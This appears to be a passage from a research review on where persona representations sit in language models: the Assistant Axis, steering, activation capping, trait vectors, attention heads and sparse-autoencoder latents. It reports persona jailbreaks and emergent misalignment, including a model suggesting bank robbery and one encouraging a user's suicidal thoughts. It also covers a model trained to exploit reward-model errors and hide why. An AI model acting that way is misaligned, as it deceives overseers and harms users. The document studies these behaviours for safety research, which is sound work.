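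These figures do not measure how much of a model's behaviour its persona controls. In the thermostat with a set point, the set point rarely changes while the temperature reading changes all day, so the set point would account for almost none of the variance in the device's internal numbers. Yet it determines when the heater comes on. Some of the variance inside persona space may also be unrelated to persona. A pirate's replies mention ships more often than an accountant's, so a direction that separates the two may also respond when a user asks about boats.

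The figures imply that an activation holds a great deal besides persona. They also suggest that persona space is more than an arbitrary subspace of the residual stream. A random subspace captures, on average, a share of the variance equal to its share of the dimensions. In these models that share would be under 10 per cent, even counting every role component. A stricter comparison would use components from prompts that vary the topic and keep the character fixed.

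### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference of means at each layer:

a = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing role vectors)

At the middle layer, the difference-of-means direction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The researchers prefer the difference of means because the first component need not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest.

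The test of the axis used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while still identifying as an AI. Each model answered questions such as "Who are you?" while being steered at a middle layer. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

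The models changed in different ways. Qwen tended to take on human identities with invented lives, Gemma usually took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did each equally often. Stronger steering shifted Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose. So the direction reliably takes models out of the Assistant character, but it doesn't determine which character replaces it.

Steering the other way, towards the Assistant, made the models harder to misuse. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, while the same questions without the character drew harmful replies 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. Steering significantly reduced the harmful replies to the jailbreaks. The models often still engaged with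 the question but gave a harmless answer, which looks more like a change of character than a refusal mechanism switching on.

The axis also transferred to base models. When Lu and colleagues gave two of them openings such as "My job is to" and steered towards the Assistant, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and less often described religious callings. These models had never learned to answer users, so this is a harder test of transfer than new questions. The result also suggests that the axis represents a broader idea of a helpful professional, which later training attached to an AI.

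### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its usual character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues tracked the target model's position on the axis while other language models played the user, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target model stayed near the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing ones, but it moved well away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

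The model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a slow drift. Lu and colleagues could use a numerical summary of that message to predict 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position on its next turn, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far it moved from its previous position. Requests for a checklist kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

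Part of this result may arise because the axis tracks the subject of a conversation as well as the character, since emotional conversations produce emotional text whoever writes it. To test whether position on the axis predicts behaviour, Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. They tried 2,750 opening turns with 440 requests each. The correlation between the position after the opening turn and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Replies were very rarely harmful when the model had started near the Assistant. But distance from the Assistant doesn't capture what kind of character the model has adopted. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, and only the demon was especially likely to give harmful replies.

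### Activation capping

Activation capping tests whether these movements matter by preventing them. With v as the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and τ as a threshold, the edit is

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap here sets a lower limit, τ, on the activation's component along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the component is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the component is 3, the minimum is −2, so the edit adds 2v and raises the component to 5.

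Lu and colleagues set the threshold from the distribution of positions in 912,000 earlier replies. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. The average Assistant reply lies roughly there, so the edit probably alters many ordinary replies as well as the ones that have drifted. They had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects (layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama).

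The best settings cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, though Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent. Overall performance did not suffer on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the method's benefits. They then replayed several long conversations with the cap in place. In one, an uncapped Llama had eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

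This is better evidence than steering with a large vector that the model ordinarily uses the direction, because the edit returns a component to a value that the model commonly produces. It is only partial evidence of necessity. If 65 to 88 per cent of jailbreaks succeed without the edit, a 60 per cent cut leaves 26 to 35 per cent succeeding, so the models can evidently produce harmful replies without falling below the threshold on this axis. The need to cap many layers also suggests that no single layer holds the persona by itself; if one did, capping it alone would be enough. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole Assistant persona, and think some of it is probably in the weights without appearing in the activations.

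In the paper's comparison, capping the first principal component reduced harm less than capping the axis did. That favours the paper's definition of the axis, but the two directions are too similar for this to show what capping an unrelated direction would do.

### Does moving one trait move others?

Several pairs of personality trait vectors are far from perpendicular, although Feng and colleagues describe the traits as approximately orthogonal (nearly perpendicular). The cosine similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless. At a cosine of 0.60, pushing an activation along one vector also moves it 60 per cent as far along the other.

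Steering with the nervous vector at α = 2 raised nervousness in the model's replies from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18 per cent as large as the main one. In another test, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector constant and varied the compassionate one. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness changed by up to 7.4. This is weak evidence that the two traits can be steered separately, because the model was already so agreeable that the compassionate vector had little effect even on agreeableness, which left little chance to see whether it affects other traits.

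Steering also changed behaviour seemingly unrelated to the target trait. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a standard set of harmful requests, and 25.3 per cent of its replies were unsafe without steering. The inventive vector raised this rate to 29.8 per cent and the careless vector to 29.1, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1 and the consistent vector to 20.5. Testing random vectors would show how much of a four-point change comes simply from disturbing the model's activations.

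These side effects count against specificity if the vector is supposed to represent nervousness alone, but if it is supposed to represent a nervous character, some carelessness may be part of that character. Feng and colleagues suspect that the overlap reflects associations in the training text, where anxious people are often inattentive. One could test whether the vector represents such a character by making the model nervous with a prompt and measuring how much more careless it becomes. If steering produces about the same mixture of nervousness and carelessness, it is probably changing something that the model represents as one character. This explanation is less plausible for a change in the rate of unsafe replies.

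Combining vectors gives further reason to doubt that traits are separate. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs the model showed both traits, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell more than 20 points below what each had reached alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable, so a third of those pairs failed this way.

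There is a theoretical reason to expect some conflict between traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proves that if two trait vectors point in partly opposite directions, no choice of strength lets the model express both traits fully, provided that trait scores respond roughly linearly to small pushes. But adding two full-strength vectors usually also makes the total push larger, so the collapse may come from the size of the push rather than from conflict between the traits. Pairing each trait vector with a random one would separate the two explanations.

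Steering along a persona direction also often makes the model less coherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, varied the steering strength across many kinds of persona. Expression of the trait peaked at moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. Personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier than style or format. The early loss of coherence suggests that the vector disturbs other things the model needs for writing, although a model with a separate control for a trait could also become incoherent at some settings.

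Some of this damage comes from the method of steering. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that adding several trait vectors together soon made the text incoherent. Learning each new vector from activations that already included the earlier shifts gave stronger personality scores for the same loss of fluency. *Steering at the Source* (2026) preserved more coherence by steering only a few attention heads instead of the full residual stream. Steering the full stream can thus control a persona less precisely than steering the parts of the model that write to it.

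## Which layers, attention heads and token positions carry a persona?

In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, researchers traced control of style to three attention heads in a single layer. Experiments on similar models point to other layers and to various token positions. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a persona, which may be one word in a prompt, a character kept up through a conversation or a manner of writing.

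### Three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa and colleagues looked for where a persona vector forms. They used system prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B adopt six personas, including evil, humorous and a defeatist persona they called "loser". For each persona, they computed a difference of means at the input and output of every attention step and every MLP, then compared the vectors from different layers.

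In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention step in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed almost constant up to the last layer. Activations from replies to 1,000 ordinary questions showed no such turn in Llama and only a weaker pattern in Qwen, so the turn is probably specific to personas. When the output of one attention step or MLP was steered at a time, only those two attention layers raised the trait scores substantially, except that the hallucination score in Qwen rose at layer 19.

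An attention step's output is the sum of what its heads write, so its persona vector is also a sum. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product of its share with the total. Heads 3, 5 and 28 stood out in Qwen's layer 20, and another three did in Llama's layer 14. They named these Style Modulation Heads. (The numbering for Llama contains an error, since one list includes both head 0 and head 32 in a layer that has only 32 heads.)

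They then compared steering these heads with steering at other sites. At each site they varied the steering strength and averaged the best trait scores that kept coherence at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, the average was 60.7 with the three heads, 28.9 with the whole attention output and 17.8 with the residual stream after the MLP. They amplified and suppressed each of the six personas, and the heads did best in 11 of the 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The heads did worse at making Llama hallucinate, scoring 38.5 against 56.3 for the residual stream just after attention.

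This is weaker evidence about the heads than it appears. If o is a head's output, W the matrix that writes it to the residual stream and f the head's persona vector, then

(o + αf)W = oW + αfW

Steering the head therefore has the same effect as adding the fixed vector fW to the residual stream at that point. The comparison shows that three heads supply a cleaner steering vector than the whole layer does, but not that the model normally uses those heads to produce personas.

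Ablation is better evidence of that. With the persona prompts in place, Izawa and colleagues set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero, starting with layer 20 and adding layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. The model stayed coherent and kept its general knowledge. But the ablation covered three layers, so the three heads in layer 20 may not be necessary by themselves. The personas also came from system prompts, and the heads may only carry those instructions forward to the reply. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models that became misaligned through fine-tuning have such heads, since those models aren't instructed to be evil.

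The effects of steering were also less sharply localised in two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, steering worked well at six attention layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread such functions more widely, but the two larger models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture.

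The steering runs also illustrate why multiple-choice scores can't replace reading the model's free text. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5 per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's text had become incoherent.

### Swapping the stored keys and values

While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer in the attention cache, or KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them. A new token can receive information about earlier text only through this cache, so the cache is an obvious place to look for a persona that lasts through a reply.

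*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with two characters: Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and Priya, an anxious, apologetic coding bootcamp graduate. While the model answered a question about a dead sourdough starter as Nurse Reyes, the researchers overwrote part of its K/V cache at every step with the cache from a run as Priya.

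The experiment used four measures. The first was how much closer the cached values in the replaced layers were to those from Priya's run than to those from the nurse's. The second was whether the activation at layer 28 was nearer to Priya's average (positive) or the nurse's (negative). The third was the number of phrases typical of Priya, and the fourth was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, used to detect repetition.

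| Layers replaced | Match to Priya in those layers | Position at layer 28 | Priya phrases per 100 words | Different words ÷ all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | +3.8 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | +4.1 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | +4.0 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

After the researchers replaced the early layers' cached values with Priya's, the model still answered as the nurse. So activations in some layers can match a persona's without the model expressing that persona. The match was a direct result of the replacement, however, and did not extend to layer 28, where the activations were still closer to the nurse's. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can resemble Priya throughout and still answer as the nurse.

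Only replacing the middle layers produced many of Priya's phrases in reasonably varied text. Replacing the late layers, or all of them, also produced her phrases, but with a lot of repetition, which inflates the count. For example, "three months" is one of her listed phrases, and the model wrote it three times in a row after the whole cache was replaced. Many of the other phrases are hesitations such as "um" and "oh no", so broken text can easily be mistaken for anxious speech. Sun and colleagues accept that the count does not measure whether a reader would recognise Priya.

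The evidence also comes from only one model, one pair of characters chosen for being unusually far apart, and one question, with ten samples of at most 50 tokens per condition. Each cache comparison uses a single sample.

Priya's cache contains her own sentences, so the model might be continuing her words rather than adopting her persona. To check this, Sun and colleagues ran the same tokens under both system prompts and swapped the caches again. Replacing layers 9 to 20 still moved the activation at layer 28 to Priya's side (+3.6), so her earlier words can't fully explain the shift.

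Izawa and colleagues studied the same Llama model, which allows a rough comparison. When Sun and colleagues replaced only layers 13 to 16, which include Izawa's layer 14, they counted 5.6 of Priya's phrases per 100 words. Layers 17 to 20 alone gave 6.2, and layers 9 to 12 gave 0.5. Layer 14 therefore can't be the only layer where attention brings a persona into new text. It could still be where the persona vector takes its final form, with later layers copying it from one token to the next.

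### From the prompt to the reply

Researchers can trace a persona named in the prompt from a known token position. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told Llama 3.2 1B that it was, for example, "a good student" or "an Asian student", and gave it about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They took the questions it answered correctly under one identity but incorrectly under another, and patched component activations from the correct run into the incorrect run.

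Patching had the largest effects in MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 of the model's 16. In the first MLP layer, patching only the position of the identity word worked almost as well as patching every position. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so their influence must pass through later layers. Several of the important middle-layer heads put extra attention weight on words for race, and this weight dropped when the researchers replaced the early MLP activations with those from a "good student" prompt. These results suggest that early MLPs process the meaning of the identity word and middle attention layers carry that meaning to the answer.

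The experimental design nearly determines where the relay starts. The prompts usually differ in one word, so the two runs differ only at that word's position until attention moves information to other positions. The finding about the middle attention layers is more informative.

It is also doubtful that there was much of a persona to trace. Each pair of identities supplied only 71 to 300 usable questions. The model correctly answered 272 questions as a good student that it missed as a bad one, but the reverse was true for 245 others. A single word seems mostly to have changed answers that were close calls. This experiment traces how a word affects an answer, which is much less than tracing a set of traits that hold together over many replies.

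In Gemma-2-2B, the last prompt token seems to carry little of a persona described in several sentences. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) gave the model such descriptions of eight characters, including a doctor and an engineer, and checked its replies for words typical of each character. These words appeared in 16 of 24 replies with the description in the prompt, and in only one without it. They still appeared in 15 when Xu kept the description but subtracted the persona's contribution from the residual stream at the last prompt token, in layer 14. Copying the full activation at that position into a prompt without the description reduced the difference between the two prompts' predictions by only about 13 per cent, and substituting a predicted activation at several layers at once did no better.

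So the state at the last prompt token is neither necessary nor sufficient for the persona in this model. Xu concludes that the model picks up the persona at each new token by attending back to the description. This explanation is likely, but Xu did not test it by blocking that attention.

In a long conversation, a model's persona can also come from its own earlier replies. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper with two small experiments, used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually starts claiming to be conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the cached keys and values at the tokens the model had written, in layers 32 to 47, by about 15 per cent along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On twelve further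 questions, the edit lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (the conscious character).

This is good evidence that stored activations help sustain a persona independently of the words, though Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary, and it covers one conversation in one model. Their other experiment suggests that the same direction represents different things at different token positions. They capped activations along the axis only while the model was writing, which kept its replies close to the Assistant. The cap barely changed activations on the user's words, and Beckmann and Butlin infer that the axis describes the user at those positions. If so, averaging over a whole conversation would mix the user's character with the model's.

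Training can make additional token positions important. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) finds that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning can be traced to the system prompt, the last prompt token and the markers that separate turns.

### Where a persona is readable and where it acts

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) tested where a model's activations differ most between statements that fit a persona and statements that don't. They used 14 personas, such as an extravert, a political conservative or a utilitarian, and recorded the activations of three models at each statement's last token. All three models have 32 layers, and the two groups of statements were furthest apart in layers 20 to 31.

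Part of this increase may reflect the scale of the activations. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the groups grew from 0.4 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31, but a measure that compares this distance with the spread inside each group rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. So the groups were already fairly distinct in layer 1, probably because the statements use different words. For example, the words alone distinguish "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" from "I am quiet and don't socialize much", without any concept of extraversion.

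The models in this study were also reading statements rather than playing characters. Cintas and colleagues did not intervene on anything, and they describe their findings as correlations. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines models that do play characters, and finds that the characters differ progressively more from the Assistant in later layers. This fits with personas being easiest to read in late layers.

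Steering usually works best before the late layers. Beckmann and Butlin cite two studies in which it peaked in a narrow band of central layers and had essentially no effect in late ones. They think a persona vector has to be in place before the model selects the computations that depend on it. Late layers would then hold the persona's results, such as the words it favours. Those results would make personas easy to tell apart, but changing them wouldn't change the computations that produced them.

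Late layers sometimes have an effect, however. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues added the vector difference between two characters to layer 28 of Llama's 32 at every token. At a moderate strength, this turned the nurse's answer into that of each of three other characters. At twice that strength, the text collapsed into repetition. They had only one sample per setting and kept only the first 120 characters of its text, so the pilot shows little more than that late steering can change the style of an answer's opening.

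Research on factual knowledge distinguishes where a model carries information from where an edit will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where a model carries a fact, does not indicate which layer to edit to change that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the relationship varies by model. Across layers, tracing results and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had picked out. Even a causal test of where a model carries information can therefore be a poor guide to where an edit will work, and a measure of separation alone, like that of Cintas and colleagues, is even weaker evidence.

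## What do feature dictionaries find, and do the features cause behaviour?

Every persona vector described so far began with a researcher choosing a trait or a character. To build a feature dictionary, researchers instead train a separate network to learn a long list of directions from a model's activations, then work out what each direction responds to. When OpenAI researchers used one to find out why bad advice had made a model malicious, several of the directions they found seemed to represent unpleasant characters.

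### From an activation to latents and back

The separate network is a sparse autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Training sets W_enc and b_enc. The function f produces the zeros, for example by replacing every negative number with zero or, in the TopK design, by keeping only the k largest numbers. Each entry in the list is the activation strength of one latent, and each latent has its own direction d. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

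x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most latents inactive, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second version because its penalty is lower. So if charm and dishonesty often occur together in the text, the dictionary may learn a separate latent for charming dishonesty, even if the model handles the two traits separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation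 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly connected to what the model does.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The dictionary covered the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version and was trained on 136 billion tokens of text. It had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active at each token.

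The researchers ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and encoded both sets of activations with this dictionary. For each latent k they computed

Δ_k = (mean activation after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before)

They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models. Then they steered the original GPT-4o at every token with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. They adjusted each latent's steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of the replies were incoherent.

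Latent 10 had the strongest effect, although nine other latents had larger increases in activation. None of those nine made the final ten, and one of the final ten ranked only 573rd by increase in activation. The increase helped to shorten the list, but it was a poor guide to which latents had the strongest effects.

A shortlist of this kind can also leave out important latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much less probable a reply would become if they reset a latent's direction to its average value. Their estimate for a latent with direction d is

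δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the reply's log-loss, which is higher for less probable replies. The study compared δ for misaligned and aligned replies to the same prompts. The 100 latents whose δ differed most included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activation changed most.

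### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that latent 10 represents a toxic persona. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering with it makes GPT-4o reply like a comically evil character. Across the fine-tuning datasets they examined, the change in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

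The reasoning that some models write before answering also provides behavioural evidence. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes referred in their reasoning to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT".

Steering the original GPT-4o toward latent 10 made it misaligned, which is evidence that the latent is sufficient to cause misalignment. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it made them less misaligned. This second result is also some evidence that those models ordinarily use the latent, because fine-tuning had raised its activation before anyone intervened. But the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best while the replies stayed coherent, rather than simply returning the latent to its earlier level, so the edit may have done more than undo the effect of fine-tuning.

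The latent does not account for all the bad behaviour. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent produced factual errors. No fine-tuned model showed the same mixture of bad behaviours as steering with any single latent produced. Fine-tuning on human-written answers also led to some replies that the judge counted as misaligned, mostly in models that had become incoherent, and latent 10 was not very active in those models.

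Fine-tuning also made some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the one whose activity fell most, which is especially active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Steering towards this "assistant persona" latent brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that best suppressed misalignment had only a limited ability to cause it when subtracted from the original model. OpenAI therefore suggests that these latents protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona latents drive it. However, the steering had a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, regardless of how far the latent's activity had fallen, so the experiment shows that the latent can suppress misalignment but not that losing it was the cause.

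### The same approach in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models with a better comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another copy on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come from training on the field in general.

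The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model from the 200 latents with the largest increases in each field and from those with the largest decreases. They picked latents whose descriptions seemed to concern such things as jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. Steering with 25 of the 126 candidates made a well-behaved copy of the model misaligned. The table shows the strongest latent in each model, with the share of replies that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent.

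| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned replies with steering | Misaligned replies after harmful fine-tuning, by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4 to 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7 to 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9 to 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7 to 26.7% |

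Each figure comes from only eight questions, with 30 replies to each. In Gemma 3, steering produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning, so steering may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. The latents also vary, which counts against a single evil persona. Given the same prompt, the three strongest in Gemma 2 produced megalomania, strict rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation.

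A control shows that the descriptions helped to identify latents that steer models towards misalignment. Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, from the same pool of 200. At their best strengths, the random latents produced coherent misalignment in an average of 0.06 per cent of replies in both Gemma 2 and Llama, and 0.20 per cent in Qwen. The latents chosen by description averaged 4.63 per cent in Gemma 2, 2.22 per cent in Llama and 3.28 per cent in Qwen. The size of the activation change, by contrast, did not correlate with how well a latent steered.

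Here too, latents sufficient to cause misalignment were not always necessary for it. Subtracting the latents that most strongly made Qwen and Gemma 2 misaligned did not reliably repair the misaligned copies. Overall, adding latents that fine-tuning had suppressed reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting those that caused it. In Llama, a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent, much as the assistant persona latent had done in GPT-4o.

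The researchers measured the activation of 23 of the latents that caused misalignment on a million web documents, to find out what kind of text these latents come from. The documents with the highest average activation included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary. The four models' training data is not public, so these results show what the latents respond to, but not which documents produced them.

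Fine-tuning on a latent's top 1,000 documents raised its activation in 21 of the 23 cases, but human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the researchers turned them into replies to user prompts. At most 4.6 per cent of replies were misaligned, and in that case 32 per cent were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was trained on new prompts and replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, up to 10.4 per cent of its replies were misaligned and few were incoherent. Similar training pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 per cent at the same learning rate. The content of the documents therefore matters, but so does presenting it as an assistant's reply.

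### The model with a hidden objective

The evidence so far concerns characters, and the closest case to a goal is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic trained to exploit errors in reward models. Reward models are networks that score a chatbot's replies during training in imitation of human judges. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers taught the model that reward models make 52 errors, all fictional, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. This suggests a goal, because a model with a goal, unlike one with only a habit, can use new knowledge to pursue it.

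Four teams who knew nothing of this training then investigated the model. Three of them had access to the training data, and only those three found the objective. The fastest team gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the feature-dictionary latents that were active, which led one researcher to the training documents about reward-model errors within 90 minutes. But an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well.

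The dictionary did better when the search started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data with that recipe finds only more recipes, but while the model was writing it, latents for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking. Anthropic reports that switching the error latents on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

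This is evidence that the latents drive one of the behaviours, but weaker evidence that they represent the objective. To put chocolate in an omelette, the model needs both information about what reward models score highly and a goal of getting high scores, so removing either would remove the chocolate. A latent for the objective itself should affect all 52 behaviours, and suppressing it should leave the model's information about the errors intact.

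Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and released it publicly. Latent 30277 was among the most active on the token that introduces the assistant. It was also active where the model quoted country populations in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, and on the training documents that described these behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a common mechanism for the different behaviours.

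That would be closer to an objective, but the evidence only shows where the latent is active. At best, this reveals the objective without showing that the latent causes the behaviour. In the original Llama, the same latent responds to chemistry, technology and machine learning. Technical content might explain why it responds to populations and decimals, but hardly why it responds to films and voting. Showing whether the latent drives the behaviour would require steering or ablating it across many of the errors.

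### Good reconstruction with the wrong latents

A dictionary can rebuild activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, so a dictionary could easily miss a character that rarely appears in its training text. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports almost no reconstruction error with under 4 per cent of the true features matched.

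In real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries with parts fixed at or near random values as a control. These scored almost as well as fully trained dictionaries on the interpretability of their latents (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on such tests therefore don't show that latents are the model's own units. The steering results for latent 10 don't depend on latents being the model's own units, because they show what its direction does, however the dictionary found it. But they don't show whether that direction is a natural part of GPT-4o or a mixture of several parts.

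### Labels from top examples

A label based on the text where a latent is most active may not describe the effect of steering with that latent. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. With strong steering towards the latent, none did. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent.

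Latent 10 is easier to label, because its top examples and the steered replies both feature villains. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a latent that is harder to label. It caused the largest increase in misalignment, at 53 per cent, and also the largest increase in endorsing users' beliefs when the model shouldn't, at 40 per cent. Its top examples are heated political commentary, and the researchers call it "provocative". If they had looked only at misalignment, they might well have called it another evil persona.

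Even an accurate label makes most latents sound more precise than they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that when a latent's effects on the output have a clear structure, they usually span several directions, so steering along one direction may also change related outputs.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Researchers commonly choose latents by how closely their activations follow a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence does not generally determine what an intervention will do, because an edit can move activations in directions that natural prompts do not. When they removed single latents, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for gradients. A probe that reads only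 the last position predicts no effect for a latent that is never active there, which probably explains some of the failures.

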